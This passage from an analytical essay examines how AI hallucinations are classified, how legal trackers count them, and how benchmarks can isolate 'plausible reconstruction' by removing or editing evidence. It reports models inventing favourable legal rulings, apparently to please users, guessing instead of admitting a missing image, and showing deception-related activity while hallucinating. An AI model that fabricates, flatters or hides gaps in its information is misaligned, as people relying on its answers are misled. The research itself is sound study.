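Defaults come from training, so a scheme that refers to training data ought to better identify where an answer came from, but that depends on which claim one checks. The training data amply support the general claim that travel policies ask for receipts, but probably contain nothing about whether this company's policy does. Bang and colleagues seem to mean the specific claim. In another of their examples, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, and the model describes its unique collections of novels. That description would fit many real bookshops, but it is an extrinsic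 hallucination because the training data contain no such shop. By that standard, the claim about receipts is extrinsic for the same reason as the form number. Both also meet the definition of intrinsic hallucination, which includes content that the input does not support, so the two classes overlap.

### Asking what the model knew

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues classify an error by whether the model had the knowledge to avoid it. They asked three small models each trivia question six times with a neutral prompt. If none of the six answers was correct, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were correct, they assumed the model knew the answer, then changed the prompt and looked for *errors despite knowledge*. They left out questions with mixed results because knowledge is a matter of degree and the cause of an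 error is harder to identify when the model partly knows the answer.

Models made such errors on 4 to 24 per cent of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model and the prompt. The rates were highest when the prompt already contained wrong answers to other questions, but some errors also occurred when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, although it had earlier named the polar bear.

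These tests concern facts stored in the model, and no model has stored a particular company's travel deadline. The scheme applies to documents only if a document the model can read counts as something it knows. In that case, a wrong answer of "30 days" is an error despite knowledge if the model had a clear scan, and an error of ignorance if the upload failed. Reconstruction can therefore be either kind of error.

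A taxonomy that sorts hallucinations by cause may have no category for errors about documents. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* describes a taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues that includes factual gaps, outdated knowledge and reasoning failures. The paper also tests whether a model invents a value missing from a supplied document, an error that fits none of these categories.

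### Two schemes closer to the distinction

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. These correspond closely to arbitrary fabrication, and they include the form number but not the deadline or the word. The remaining errors don't form a class of their own, because they include misconceptions learned in training and digits that a model misreads the same way every time, as well as defaults.

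Asadi and colleagues separate mirages from hallucinations by what the user supplied. They define a hallucination as adding ungrounded details "within a valid epistemic frame", such as a made-up citation in an essay the user requested. In a mirage, the frame itself is false, because the model behaves as if it had received an image and bases the rest of the conversation on it. The distinction is useful because a missing policy undermines every answer about the policy, not just one detail. But a mirage can contain both kinds of content. If the policy had never arrived, "30 days" and "TR-4471" would be part of the same mirage.

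| Scheme | Deadline | Form number | Word | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Factuality and faithfulness | Factuality and faithfulness | Faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Fits both classes | Intrinsic | Fits both classes |
| Simhi and colleagues, extended to documents | Error despite knowledge | Ignorance | Error despite knowledge | Not an error |
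| Farquhar and colleagues | Excluded | Confabulation | Excluded | Not an error |
| Asadi and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Origin of the content | Reconstruction | Arbitrary fabrication | Reconstruction | Reconstruction |

The first three schemes compare the finished answer with a document, the world or the training data. This is a sensible way to classify errors, because in principle anyone with the answer and the source can do it, and two people will often agree. But whether an error is plausible reconstruction depends on where the content came from, which the answer may not reveal. A model that takes "30 days" from the rule about booking flights and a model that takes it from its prior write the same sentence. A scheme that only compares the sentence with the policy has to put both errors in the same category.

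### How lawyers sort the errors

Lawyers have had to classify AI errors for practical reasons. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. He labels the content as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and records whether it concerned case law, exhibits or something else. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, he lists ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

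*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. He largely attributes the decline to better models and tools.

That may be right, but the database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and some are much easier to notice than others. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. An opposing lawyer who can't find a cited case knows at once that something is wrong, but a wrong account of a real case's ruling is harder to notice. A total that combines all three labels can't show whether errors are becoming rarer or harder to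 see.

Other legal schemes make finer divisions. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five types:

- a case that doesn't exist
- a citation that leads to a different case from the one named
- a page reference that doesn't support the point
- a quotation that isn't word for word
- a real case that doesn't stand for what the filing claims

Lexis plans to use four similar descriptions to explain suspected hallucinations to users of its legal database, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) concludes that a taxonomy "continues to evade us".

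These types correspond to different kinds of checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on file. The tool can detect a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but finding that a real case doesn't support the argument requires reading it carefully. Similarly, an employee can search for a form number, while a wrong deadline can look normal. The comparison is loose, though, because if a lawyer filed the travel policy as an exhibit and relied on the model's account of it, the form number and the 30-day deadline would both misrepresent a real document.

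Some misrepresented cases may well be reconstructions. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that invented legal content often favours the user who asked for it. It suggests that this happens because models are more likely to answer wrongly than to answer "I don't know". That would explain why they invent rulings, but not why the rulings are favourable. The bias could come from the conventions of legal briefs, since lawyers mostly cite cases that help their side and a helpful ruling is therefore the most likely one. It could also come from a general tendency to please users. Asking for a neutral summary of the same case would help to separate the two explanations, because only a tendency to please would still favour the user.

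### A different cause?

To count as a distinct kind of error, plausible reconstruction would need to have a different cause from arbitrary fabrication, produce a different pattern of errors, respond differently to checks and call for a different remedy.

When the document is missing, both errors have the same cause, because the model draws deadlines and form numbers alike from its prior. The prior strongly favours a particular deadline but no particular form number. Many errors fall between these two cases. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Each chatbot's answer is a plausible expansion, but nothing in the question favours one over the others.

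The causes differ more when the document is present and legible, because reconstruction can also override text that is there, while arbitrary fabrication only fills gaps. A strong prior can outweigh the evidence on the page, as when a model turns "sdanartd" back into "standard". But if the policy did contain a form number, a flat prior would favor no other number over it, so even weak evidence from the page would make the printed number the most likely. A model that got it wrong would probably have misread a digit.

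This is the best argument for treating reconstruction as distinct. The two errors differ only in how sharply the prior peaks, but a prior can override the text only if it peaks sharply enough. Models also replaced clearly legible names in the Uruguayan archive, which is a difficulty for the argument because a person's name seldom has one obvious default. Some of the replacements may have been more common names, or names from elsewhere in the records. The archive can't settle the question without a count of which names replaced which.

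### A different pattern?

Fabrications can also repeat, so repetition alone does not distinguish them from reconstructions. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, many of the invented package names came back every time the prompt was rerun.

Reconstructions can also vary. Asadi and colleagues argue that descriptions of missing medical images "do not reflect normal or default conditions", because they lean towards disease. By "default" they mean a healthy patient, not the model's most likely answer, so this does not show that the model's answers departed from its prior. But Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses were spread over many diseases. When a prior makes several answers moderately likely, the overall pattern of errors is predictable, but individual errors are not.

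Agreement between different models is a better sign of reconstruction than repetition by one model, because a reconstruction is something that another model, or a person who knows the genre, could also have guessed. Models from three companies filled the gaps in the E.L.I.A. specification with the same programming conventions, while most of the invented package names came from only one model. This evidence fits the claim reasonably well, though the two studies dealt with very different material.

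### Different checks and remedies?

Repeating the question catches most errors in form numbers but few in deadlines. An answer that stays the same each time isn't necessarily a reconstruction, because a consistent misreading or a misconception would also persist. Evidence removal and against-default edits are more specific, although either can misclassify a number taken from the booking rule as a reconstruction. Reconstructions therefore respond differently to checks than other errors do, but no single check is enough to identify them.

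Remedies provide the weakest support for treating plausible reconstruction as a distinct kind of error. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to give entirely factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, compared with 0.8 to 3.2 per cent of those they made because they did not know it. They conclude that better prompting may help a model that has the knowledge, while a model that lacks it needs an outside source or should decline to answer.

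The comparison is less striking than it looks because of how the researchers chose the questions. For errors despite knowledge, they used questions that the models had answered correctly six times out of six with another prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have restored some of the right answers. For errors of ignorance, they used questions that the models got wrong every time. Their practical advice is still reasonable, but it separates missing knowledge from unused knowledge, and reconstruction includes both. If an employee's upload of a policy failed, attaching it again would stop the model inventing a form number, but if the policy arrived intact, the employee needs a model that reads it.

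Supplying sources is only a partial remedy. Legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library cites. A penalty for wrong answers is the only remedy that affects typical and arbitrary content differently. With a small penalty, guessing a form number lowers a model's expected score, but guessing a deadline does not, because a typical deadline is more likely to be right.

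The case for a distinct kind of error therefore depends mainly on overriding, where the document is legible and the evidence supports something closer to a difference in kind between reconstruction and fabrication. When the document is missing, the evidence supports a difference of degree, though one with large practical consequences.

### The view that everything is a guess

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a reason to doubt even that much. It compares a language model to a student who guesses on exams. On a multiple-choice question, the student fills in C. Asked who invented something in American history, he could write "Thomas Edison" and be right perhaps one time in ten. "John Smith" would be right about one time in 10,000, and an invented essay on the cotton gin one time in a million. Embarrassment stops most students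 well before the essay. A model has no shame and is trained to predict text, so it keeps guessing.

The student does the same thing each time, and only the odds of being right change. On this view, those odds are high for "30 days" and low for "TR-4471", and giving the two errors separate names marks only a difference of degree.

One reply is that the odds matter to anyone who relies on the answer, because people will trust a guess that is right 60 per cent of the time in a way they would never trust one that is right once in 10,000. A stronger reply is that Alexander's student doesn't know the answer, whereas a model with a clear copy of the policy has the right deadline in front of it. A student who wrote "Thomas Edison" with the textbook open at the page on Eli Whitney would not be guessing. Simhi and colleagues' errors despite knowledge are a similar problem for the essay, because the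 models gave the right answer six times before they gave a wrong one.

Alexander also cites research in which models showed internal activity related to deception while hallucinating, and concludes that a model knows its guess is probably wrong. Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten were unconvinced, and one pointed to brain-imaging studies in which true and false memories produced different activity even though people endorsed both equally. A difference in internal activity therefore need not mean that the model knows its guess is probably wrong. Alexander's account is also less convincing for defaults than for invented essays, because a guess of "30 days" has a good chance of being right, so the model has little reason to treat it as a bluff.

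Several readers preferred the word "confabulation", which neurologists use for false memories that fill a gap without intent to deceive. That sense covers both the deadline and the form number. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for arbitrary errors, so anyone who finds the word in a paper has to check which meaning applies.

### Mixed answers and hidden origins

A single answer can contain both kinds of error. Willison (2026) reproduces a newspaper's correction about Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the newspaper printed. The summary may have been a fair account of what he thinks, or of what a Conservative leader would be expected to think, but he had not said those words.

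One solution is to classify each claim instead of the whole answer, as Charlotin does when he records 18 separate items for *Mata*. This works for "submit Form TR-4471", where the form is typical and the digits are arbitrary. It doesn't work for the "14 days" that a model gave when reading a faint scan, because that number came from both the model's prior and the page. In such cases, it is more useful to ask how much the answer depended on each, which is a matter of degree.

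Often nobody can find out where a particular error came from. In October 2026, Charlotin's database had 587 American entries involving lawyers, according to the legal data company Vaquill, and 466 of them marked the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". Without knowing which model was used, nobody can repeat the prompt on it. For misrepresented cases, even the involvement of AI can be doubtful, because lawyers were distorting precedents long before chatbots existed, as the New York State Bar Association's article notes.

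But a distinction can be real even if we can't detect it in every case. A doctor usually can't say whether smoking caused one patient's lung cancer, yet comparing smokers with non-smokers shows that smoking causes many cases. Similarly, a researcher with access to a model can give it 100 policies with unusual deadlines and count how many of its errors match the usual deadline. This supports using the concept to test models. The concept is less useful for recording incidents, because whoever keeps the register will often have to leave an error's origin blank.

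### One word for every mistake

Mike Caulfield, who writes about how people check information, has complained that people now use "hallucination" for every mistake an AI makes. The four cases at the start of this section support his complaint. They are a contradiction, an invention, a silent correction and a true statement, and each counts as a hallucination under at least one published scheme. Bang and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often don't specify which type of hallucination their tests measure.

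A broad word like "hallucination" has some merit in court, because a judge who finds a false citation needs to establish that it is false and who is responsible for it, and usually can't learn how the model produced it. Judges disagree about the word, though. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, quotes a 2025 Australian federal judgment that objects to "hallucinations" as a term that "seeks to legitimise" the use of AI, and prefers plain words such as "fabricated" and "false". Three Californian appeal judges found the term "particularly apt", because the lawyer takes the invented facts and law as real.

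The Australian objection applies more strongly to "plausible reconstruction", which could describe the careful work of an archivist. The term helps explain how a wrong deadline got into an answer, but anyone who uses it in a report to the employee or the court should also state that the deadline is wrong.

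## What evaluation suites measure and how tests can isolate reconstruction

The public test sets developers use to compare models on hallucination mostly measure something broader than reconstruction. They count errors without recording whether the wrong content was typical or arbitrary.

### What seven suites count as an error

Some suites give the model no document, so they cannot show whether it reads one. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, with each answer marked as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also consists of factual questions, and its scoring subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Bang and colleagues would class both as tests of factuality, not hallucination.

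HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data. Its new tasks include one that asks for short facts, one that asks for long answers, and one that asks about things that don't exist and expects the model to decline. Agnimo and colleagues explain the scoring. For long answers, a model splits the text into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. The score rises with the share of claims that Wikipedia supports and with the number of supported claims, up to 32, so a supported generality counts as much as a supported rare detail. For things that don't exist, the score depends only on whether the model declined, so describing an imaginary bookshop in terms that fit any bookshop scores the same as inventing its street address.

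The other four suites supply a text. RAGTruth, which Agnimo and colleagues used for the marked answers in their detector tests, contains summaries, answers and descriptions of data. It counts an unsupported statement as an error even if the statement is true. Six older models wrote those texts, so RAGTruth is more useful for testing detectors than for ranking current models. FaithBench contains human-labelled summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Vectara, a search company, has models summarise documents and uses a detector to estimate how many summaries contain unsupported content. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding supplies a long document and a request, and judge models check whether the answer fulfils the request and is supported by the document.

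| Suite | What the model receives | What counts as an error | Does a label separate typical from arbitrary content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A question | A wrong answer | No |
| AA-Omniscience | A question | A wrong answer, with a penalty | No |
| HalluLens (new tasks) | A question or writing task | A wrong or unsupported claim, or a failure to decline | No |
| RAGTruth | A text or data, and a task | Any conflicting or unsupported statement | No |
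| FaithBench | A text to summarise | Unsupported content that people judge unwanted | Partly |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A text to summarise | A summary that a detector finds inconsistent | No |
| FACTS Grounding | A long document and a request | An unsupported claim, or an answer that misses the request | No |

FaithBench comes closest because it has a "benign" label for additions supported by common sense or general knowledge. Advice to keep receipts might get that label, but Form TR-4471 would not. A "30 days" deadline that contradicts the policy isn't benign either, even though it comes from the same kind of expectation.

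Some newer suites describe errors in more detail. *GRACE* (2026) checks a model's reasoning one step at a time and labels each step that departs from the supplied text with an error category and an explanation. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by cause. It tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9 per cent right. The category "prior knowledge override" covers answers that follow a familiar scientific pattern even though the evidence in the image contradicts it. It accounted for 21.5 per cent of errors in the median model, second to imprecise reading of images at 33.4 per cent.

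That is the closest thing to a count of reconstruction in current models, but the label comes from inspecting a wrong answer and inferring its cause, which the answer alone may not reveal. Finding the cause requires changing the model's input.

### Why ordinary documents hide the problem

In an ordinary collection where 60 per cent of travel policies allow 30 days, a model that ignores them all and answers "30 days" scores 60 per cent. Now suppose a model reads a fraction r of the policies correctly and answers "30 days" for the rest. Its accuracy is

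r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 + 0.4r

A score of 90 per cent then means that r is 0.75, so the model ignored one policy in four. If the policies are edited so that none allows 30 days, the same model's accuracy is r, or 75 per cent. On the unedited policies, a model that always reads scores only 40 percentage points higher than one that never reads.

In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) showed models two photographs, one with an added object, and asked whether both could show the same scene. LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered yes to all 300 questions. It scored 50 per cent because the researchers had made yes the correct answer to exactly half of them, and it scored 50 per cent again when they removed the photographs. If yes had been correct for 90 per cent of the questions, answering yes every time would have scored 90 per cent.

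### Running a benchmark without its images

Removing the evidence from an existing benchmark can reveal this problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks of questions about images and video, with and without the visual material. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy without it. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones towards the top.

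The ratio overstates how much a model can infer from the questions alone because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 70 per cent right with the images and guesses at random without them keeps 71 per cent of its accuracy, even though random guessing uses no information from the questions.

The same correction matters for MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 got 76 per cent right with images and 48 per cent without, so it kept 63 per cent of its accuracy. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both scores to account for random guessing lowers that share to 45 per cent. This is still high for a benchmark whose designers had tried to filter out questions that a model could answer from the text alone.

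Asadi and colleagues also state that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than it gained from the images, but their own results include two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscopy, it got 32 per cent right without images and gained another 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA, a medical set, it got 38 per cent right without images and gained 40 points. The general finding still holds, but this model depended on the images more than the averages suggest.

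In one experiment, they trained a language model that can't process images, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The training data was the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a part of the benchmark not used in training, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the official ones.

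The small model was trained on about 573,000 questions from the same source as the test, so it could learn which answers tend to be correct there. In effect, it learned the default answer for each kind of question in ReXVQA. The radiologists had no comparable practice. The result therefore doesn't mean that a written question reveals what is in a patient's chest. It is strong evidence that a model can score high on this benchmark without looking at the images, but weak evidence of how often the larger models did so.

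### Removing the questions a model can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure, B-Clean, for comparing models more fairly. It runs every candidate model on the benchmark without images, removes each question that any model answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. The prompts in the image-free run do not mention that the images are missing, because GPT-5.1 had answered fewer questions correctly when told to guess.

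They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three benchmarks. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each, leaving 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Accuracy usually fell, most on MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

B-Clean removes many questions only because a model guessed the answer. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent. B-Clean would therefore discard more than half of a four-option benchmark even if every question were sound, and each additional model would increase that share. Running each model several times and removing only the questions it gets right more often than chance would discard fewer sound questions.

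The surviving questions are also unusual, because every candidate model answered them wrongly without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would therefore score zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from random choice among five options. Another possible reason is that the procedure tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong.

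The ranking of two models changed slightly on two of the three benchmarks. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions. The researchers warn that B-Clean can miss questions that a model could guess, and that its scores apply only to the models used in the cleaning.

### Counting admissions that an image is missing

Accuracy without images measures what a model can guess. Measuring whether its responses acknowledge the missing image requires a separate count. Han and colleagues report both, and their classifier counted an acknowledgment only if the response cited the missing image and gave no concrete answer.

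| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Admitted that the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |

Overall, the 28 models admitted that the image was missing in 9.2 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in none. The prompt asked for an answer, which discourages admissions, and a model that mentioned the missing image but still guessed got no credit. Even so, rates ranged from 0 to 51 per cent under broadly the same instructions, which suggests that whether a model admits the gap depends heavily on how its company trains it. General ability has little to do with it, since two of the three most accurate models admitted the gap in almost half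 the cases and the most accurate one hardly ever did.

The two measures also have to be read together. GPT-6 Astra was less accurate than Gemini 4 Argon without images because it declined to answer more often. When each model answered without reporting that the image was missing, GPT-6 Astra got about 38 per cent of the questions right and Gemini about 32 per cent.

The same problem affects Suhas and colleagues' results. Without photographs, Gemma 4 scored 0 per cent when asked whether two views matched and 1.7 per cent when asked which of two objects was nearer to a third. Random choice would score about 50 per cent on both, so the model must have stopped choosing between the options. A score of zero without the evidence can mean that the model declined to answer, so it doesn't show whether the question was guessable.

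### Documents that contradict the default

Removing the evidence shows the model's default answer, but not what the model does when it has the evidence. Testing that requires documents whose content differs from the default answer.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes about 1,000 long passages that support false answers to school science questions, for example that wood is magnetic. A language model wrote the passages, which were then checked to make sure they didn't also support the usual answer. The models under test had to choose an answer "using only the information provided in the context". A model that ignores the passage will choose the answer it learned in training.

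FaithEval's main score doesn't separate answers drawn from a model's prior knowledge from other mistakes. If the passage says wood is magnetic, a model that answers "buoyant" has probably relied on prior knowledge, while a model that picks an unrelated option may have misread the passage. Both answers score zero. Because the questions are multiple choice, anyone with the raw answers could count the two kinds of error separately.

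In another 2,400 FaithEval problems, a language model has removed the answer from the passage, so the correct response is "unknown". The 18 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower on these than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium fell the most, from 75.8 to 7.4 per cent. But failing to answer "unknown" isn't always reconstruction. One question asks whether more commuters in Dallas shared cars or used public transport in 2009, and the passage has figures only for 2015. A model that answers with the 2015 figures has read the passage but applied them to the wrong year.

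*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured each model's default answers separately by asking six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places without a document. The researchers then supplied a document containing the answer, in its original form and in several edited forms, and recorded whether the model gave its earlier answer, the document's answer or neither.

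Without the reference document, for example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. With the document, which said 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the dose in the document to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 12 mg or 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

ClashEval and FaithEval score the same behaviour in opposite ways. In ClashEval, when GPT-4o had answered correctly before seeing a document that gave a wrong answer, it switched to the document's answer 61 per cent of the time. ClashEval counts this as a failure because it tests whether models notice false material in search results. FaithEval would count it as a success because it tests whether models follow the document. Both aims are reasonable, but a developer who trains a model to do well on ClashEval may be training it to overrule unusual documents. If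 a company's travel policy sets an unusual deadline of 17 days, for example, an employee who asks about it needs that figure, because the policy itself determines the deadline.

The conflict between what a model expects and what it is shown is easier to see with pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to count features in edited images of familiar things, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models made no errors on a set of unedited images, but their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent on the main test and 2.12 per cent for animals with an extra leg. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent, which suggests that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer.

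Newer models still make the same error, though less often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary image and an edited one. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images to 49.5 per cent on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best of the models on the ordinary images, at 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the edited ones. Anyone choosing the top model on the ordinary images alone would have picked one that did worse than average on the edited images.

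Models also missed removals more often than additions, giving the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of images with something removed and 22 to 36 per cent of images with something added. If the same is true when models read documents, a test that only changes deadlines will underestimate how often they supply a clause that a policy lacks. A fair test should also delete some clauses.

### Counting where the errors land

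Accuracy on edited documents still mixes reconstruction with ordinary mistakes. Suppose two models each answer questions about 100 edited travel policies, none of which allows 30 days, and each gets 20 wrong. The first model answers "30 days" in 16 of its 20 errors and the second in 2. Both have an accuracy of 80 per cent. The default-match share separates them:

D = errors that equal the default ÷ all errors

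It is 16/20, or 80 per cent, for the first model and 2/20, or 10 per cent, for the second.

Some errors will match the default by accident, so the share needs a baseline. If an arbitrary error is equally likely to be any of m possible wrong answers, the expected share is b = 1/m. With ten plausible wrong deadlines, b is 10 per cent, and 20 arbitrary errors should include two answers of "30 days" on average, which is the number the second model produced. The probability of getting 16 or more such answers by accident is less than one in a trillion.

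The baseline also allows a rough estimate of how many errors are reconstructions. If a fraction ρ of the errors are reconstructions that always land on the default, and the rest land there with probability b, then D = ρ + (1 − ρ)b. Rearranging gives

ρ = (D − b) ÷ (1 − b)

This is 0.7/0.9, or 78 per cent, for the first model (about 16 of its 20 errors) and zero for the second.

With only 20 errors, these figures are imprecise. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the first model's share runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, and for the second from about 3 to 30 per cent. Twenty errors are enough to distinguish these two models, but not to rank two models with shares of 60 and 75 per cent.

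Alzahrani and colleagues make essentially this calculation. On their edited images, 39.1 per cent of answers gave the usual count and 11.4 per cent gave another wrong number, so 77 per cent of errors matched the usual count. They argue that errors from poor counting would have spread over different numbers. But each question had only four options, three of them wrong, so random errors would match the usual count about a third of the time. With b at one third, the formula puts reconstruction at about 66 per cent of errors. When the models had to write the number themselves, 74 per cent of errors still matched the usual count, so the options can't have produced the pattern.

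The figure that Vo and colleagues emphasise, 75.70 per cent, is easy to mistake for the same quantity. It is the share of all answers that match the expected one, including the correct answers in the total. Dividing it by the 82.95 per cent of answers that were wrong gives a default-match share of about 91 per cent. (This is approximate, because the accuracy figure includes some unedited optical illusions.)

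One of their tests shows that a default can also come from the page. They drew grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell and asked about that cell. Fifty-six per cent of the wrong counts fitted the pattern. The researchers invented the grids, so no model could have known them from training. In a table of deadlines where one row has 17 and all the rest have 30, a model could likewise report the 17 as 30.

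The share in the last column is the third column divided by the sum of the third and fourth. A high share can come from very few errors, as the models in *ClashEval* show in cases where the document was right and the model's earlier answer was wrong.

| Model | Gave the document's answer | Gave its earlier answer | Gave neither | Default-match share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 42% |
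| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% | 20% |

Llama 3's default-match share is half GPT-4o's, but both models fell back on their earlier answers in 4.1 per cent of cases. Llama 3's share is lower only because it made many more errors of other kinds, so a suite should report the number of default errors per document as well as the share. These models followed a correct document most of the time, in contrast to the results for the pictures with extra legs. Typed text gives a model much stronger evidence than an image does, and most of the ClashEval questions concern details for which the model's prior was probably weak.

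The baseline of 1/m is also too simple for real documents, because misreadings aren't spread evenly. A model is more likely to misread 80 as 30 than 17, so a tester should avoid edited values that look like the default. The tester should also remove any other "30" from the policy, including the one in the rule about booking flights. A control gives a better baseline, as when Kawakatsu and Ishiyama replaced the arithmetic sign with a triangle. For deadlines, the tester could put the same numbers in a field with no usual value, such as a room number, and count how often the model misreads them as 30.

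### When an edit looks like a mistake

Models may reject edited content because they suspect an error, as a careful reader might doubt a picture of a three-legged bird or a pharmacist might question a dose of 300 mg where 30 mg is normal. If so, these tests measure good judgement as well as failure to read. ClashEval supports this explanation, because models followed the document less often the further the edited value was from the original. They were also more likely to follow it when they had been less sure of the answer they gave before seeing it, as Bayes' rule predicts.

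But suspicion doesn't justify the models' answers. The pharmacist would point out that the document says 300 mg and that this looks wrong. GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which appeared in neither the edited document nor the original.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested the objection more directly by warning models that some images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they saw. If the models had noticed the extra legs and dismissed them as errors, the warning should have solved most of the problem. It raised average accuracy on the edited images by only 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points. Deliberate correction may still explain some of the wrong counts, but it can't be the main cause.

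Testers can also choose edits that a reader would have no reason to correct, such as an unusual but sensible deadline of 17 days rather than one of 1,700. They then have to change everything that depends on the edit. If the policy says 17 days but keeps a worked example in which a trip ending on 1 March has a deadline of 31 March, the model has some reason to answer 30. Real documents with unusual content avoid both problems but are harder to find. ClashEval includes cases of this kind, in which the unedited document was right and the model's earlier answer was wrong.

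### Whose default?

To count default matches, a tester has to know each model's default, because models don't all share one. A tester can reasonably assume the default for the number of legs on a bird. For the olanzapine question, a tester would naturally have taken the true dose of 30 mg as the expected answer, but GPT-4o's default was 20. A tester who looked only for 30 would have classified GPT-4o's answers of "20" as other errors and found no reconstruction.

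ClashEval first asks each model the question without the document to find its default answer. Asking several times would be better, since a model may have more than one common default. This method doesn't reveal a default when the model declines to answer, and GPT-6 Astra now declines almost half the time when an image is missing. Telling it to guess may not reveal the same default, since that instruction changed how GPT-5.1 answered. A test could instead ask what most travel policies say, but the model's answer may differ from what it writes when it doesn't read a particular policy.

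If each model gets edits that differ from its own default, the models no longer take the same test. A compromise is to collect the defaults of all the models and choose a value that none of them produced. Every model then sees the same documents, and the tester compares each model's errors with that model's own default.

### When the test becomes training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which can include public benchmarks. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of common misconceptions, had lost much of its value partly for this reason. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a dataset in the prompt made models more accurate when they answered without images.

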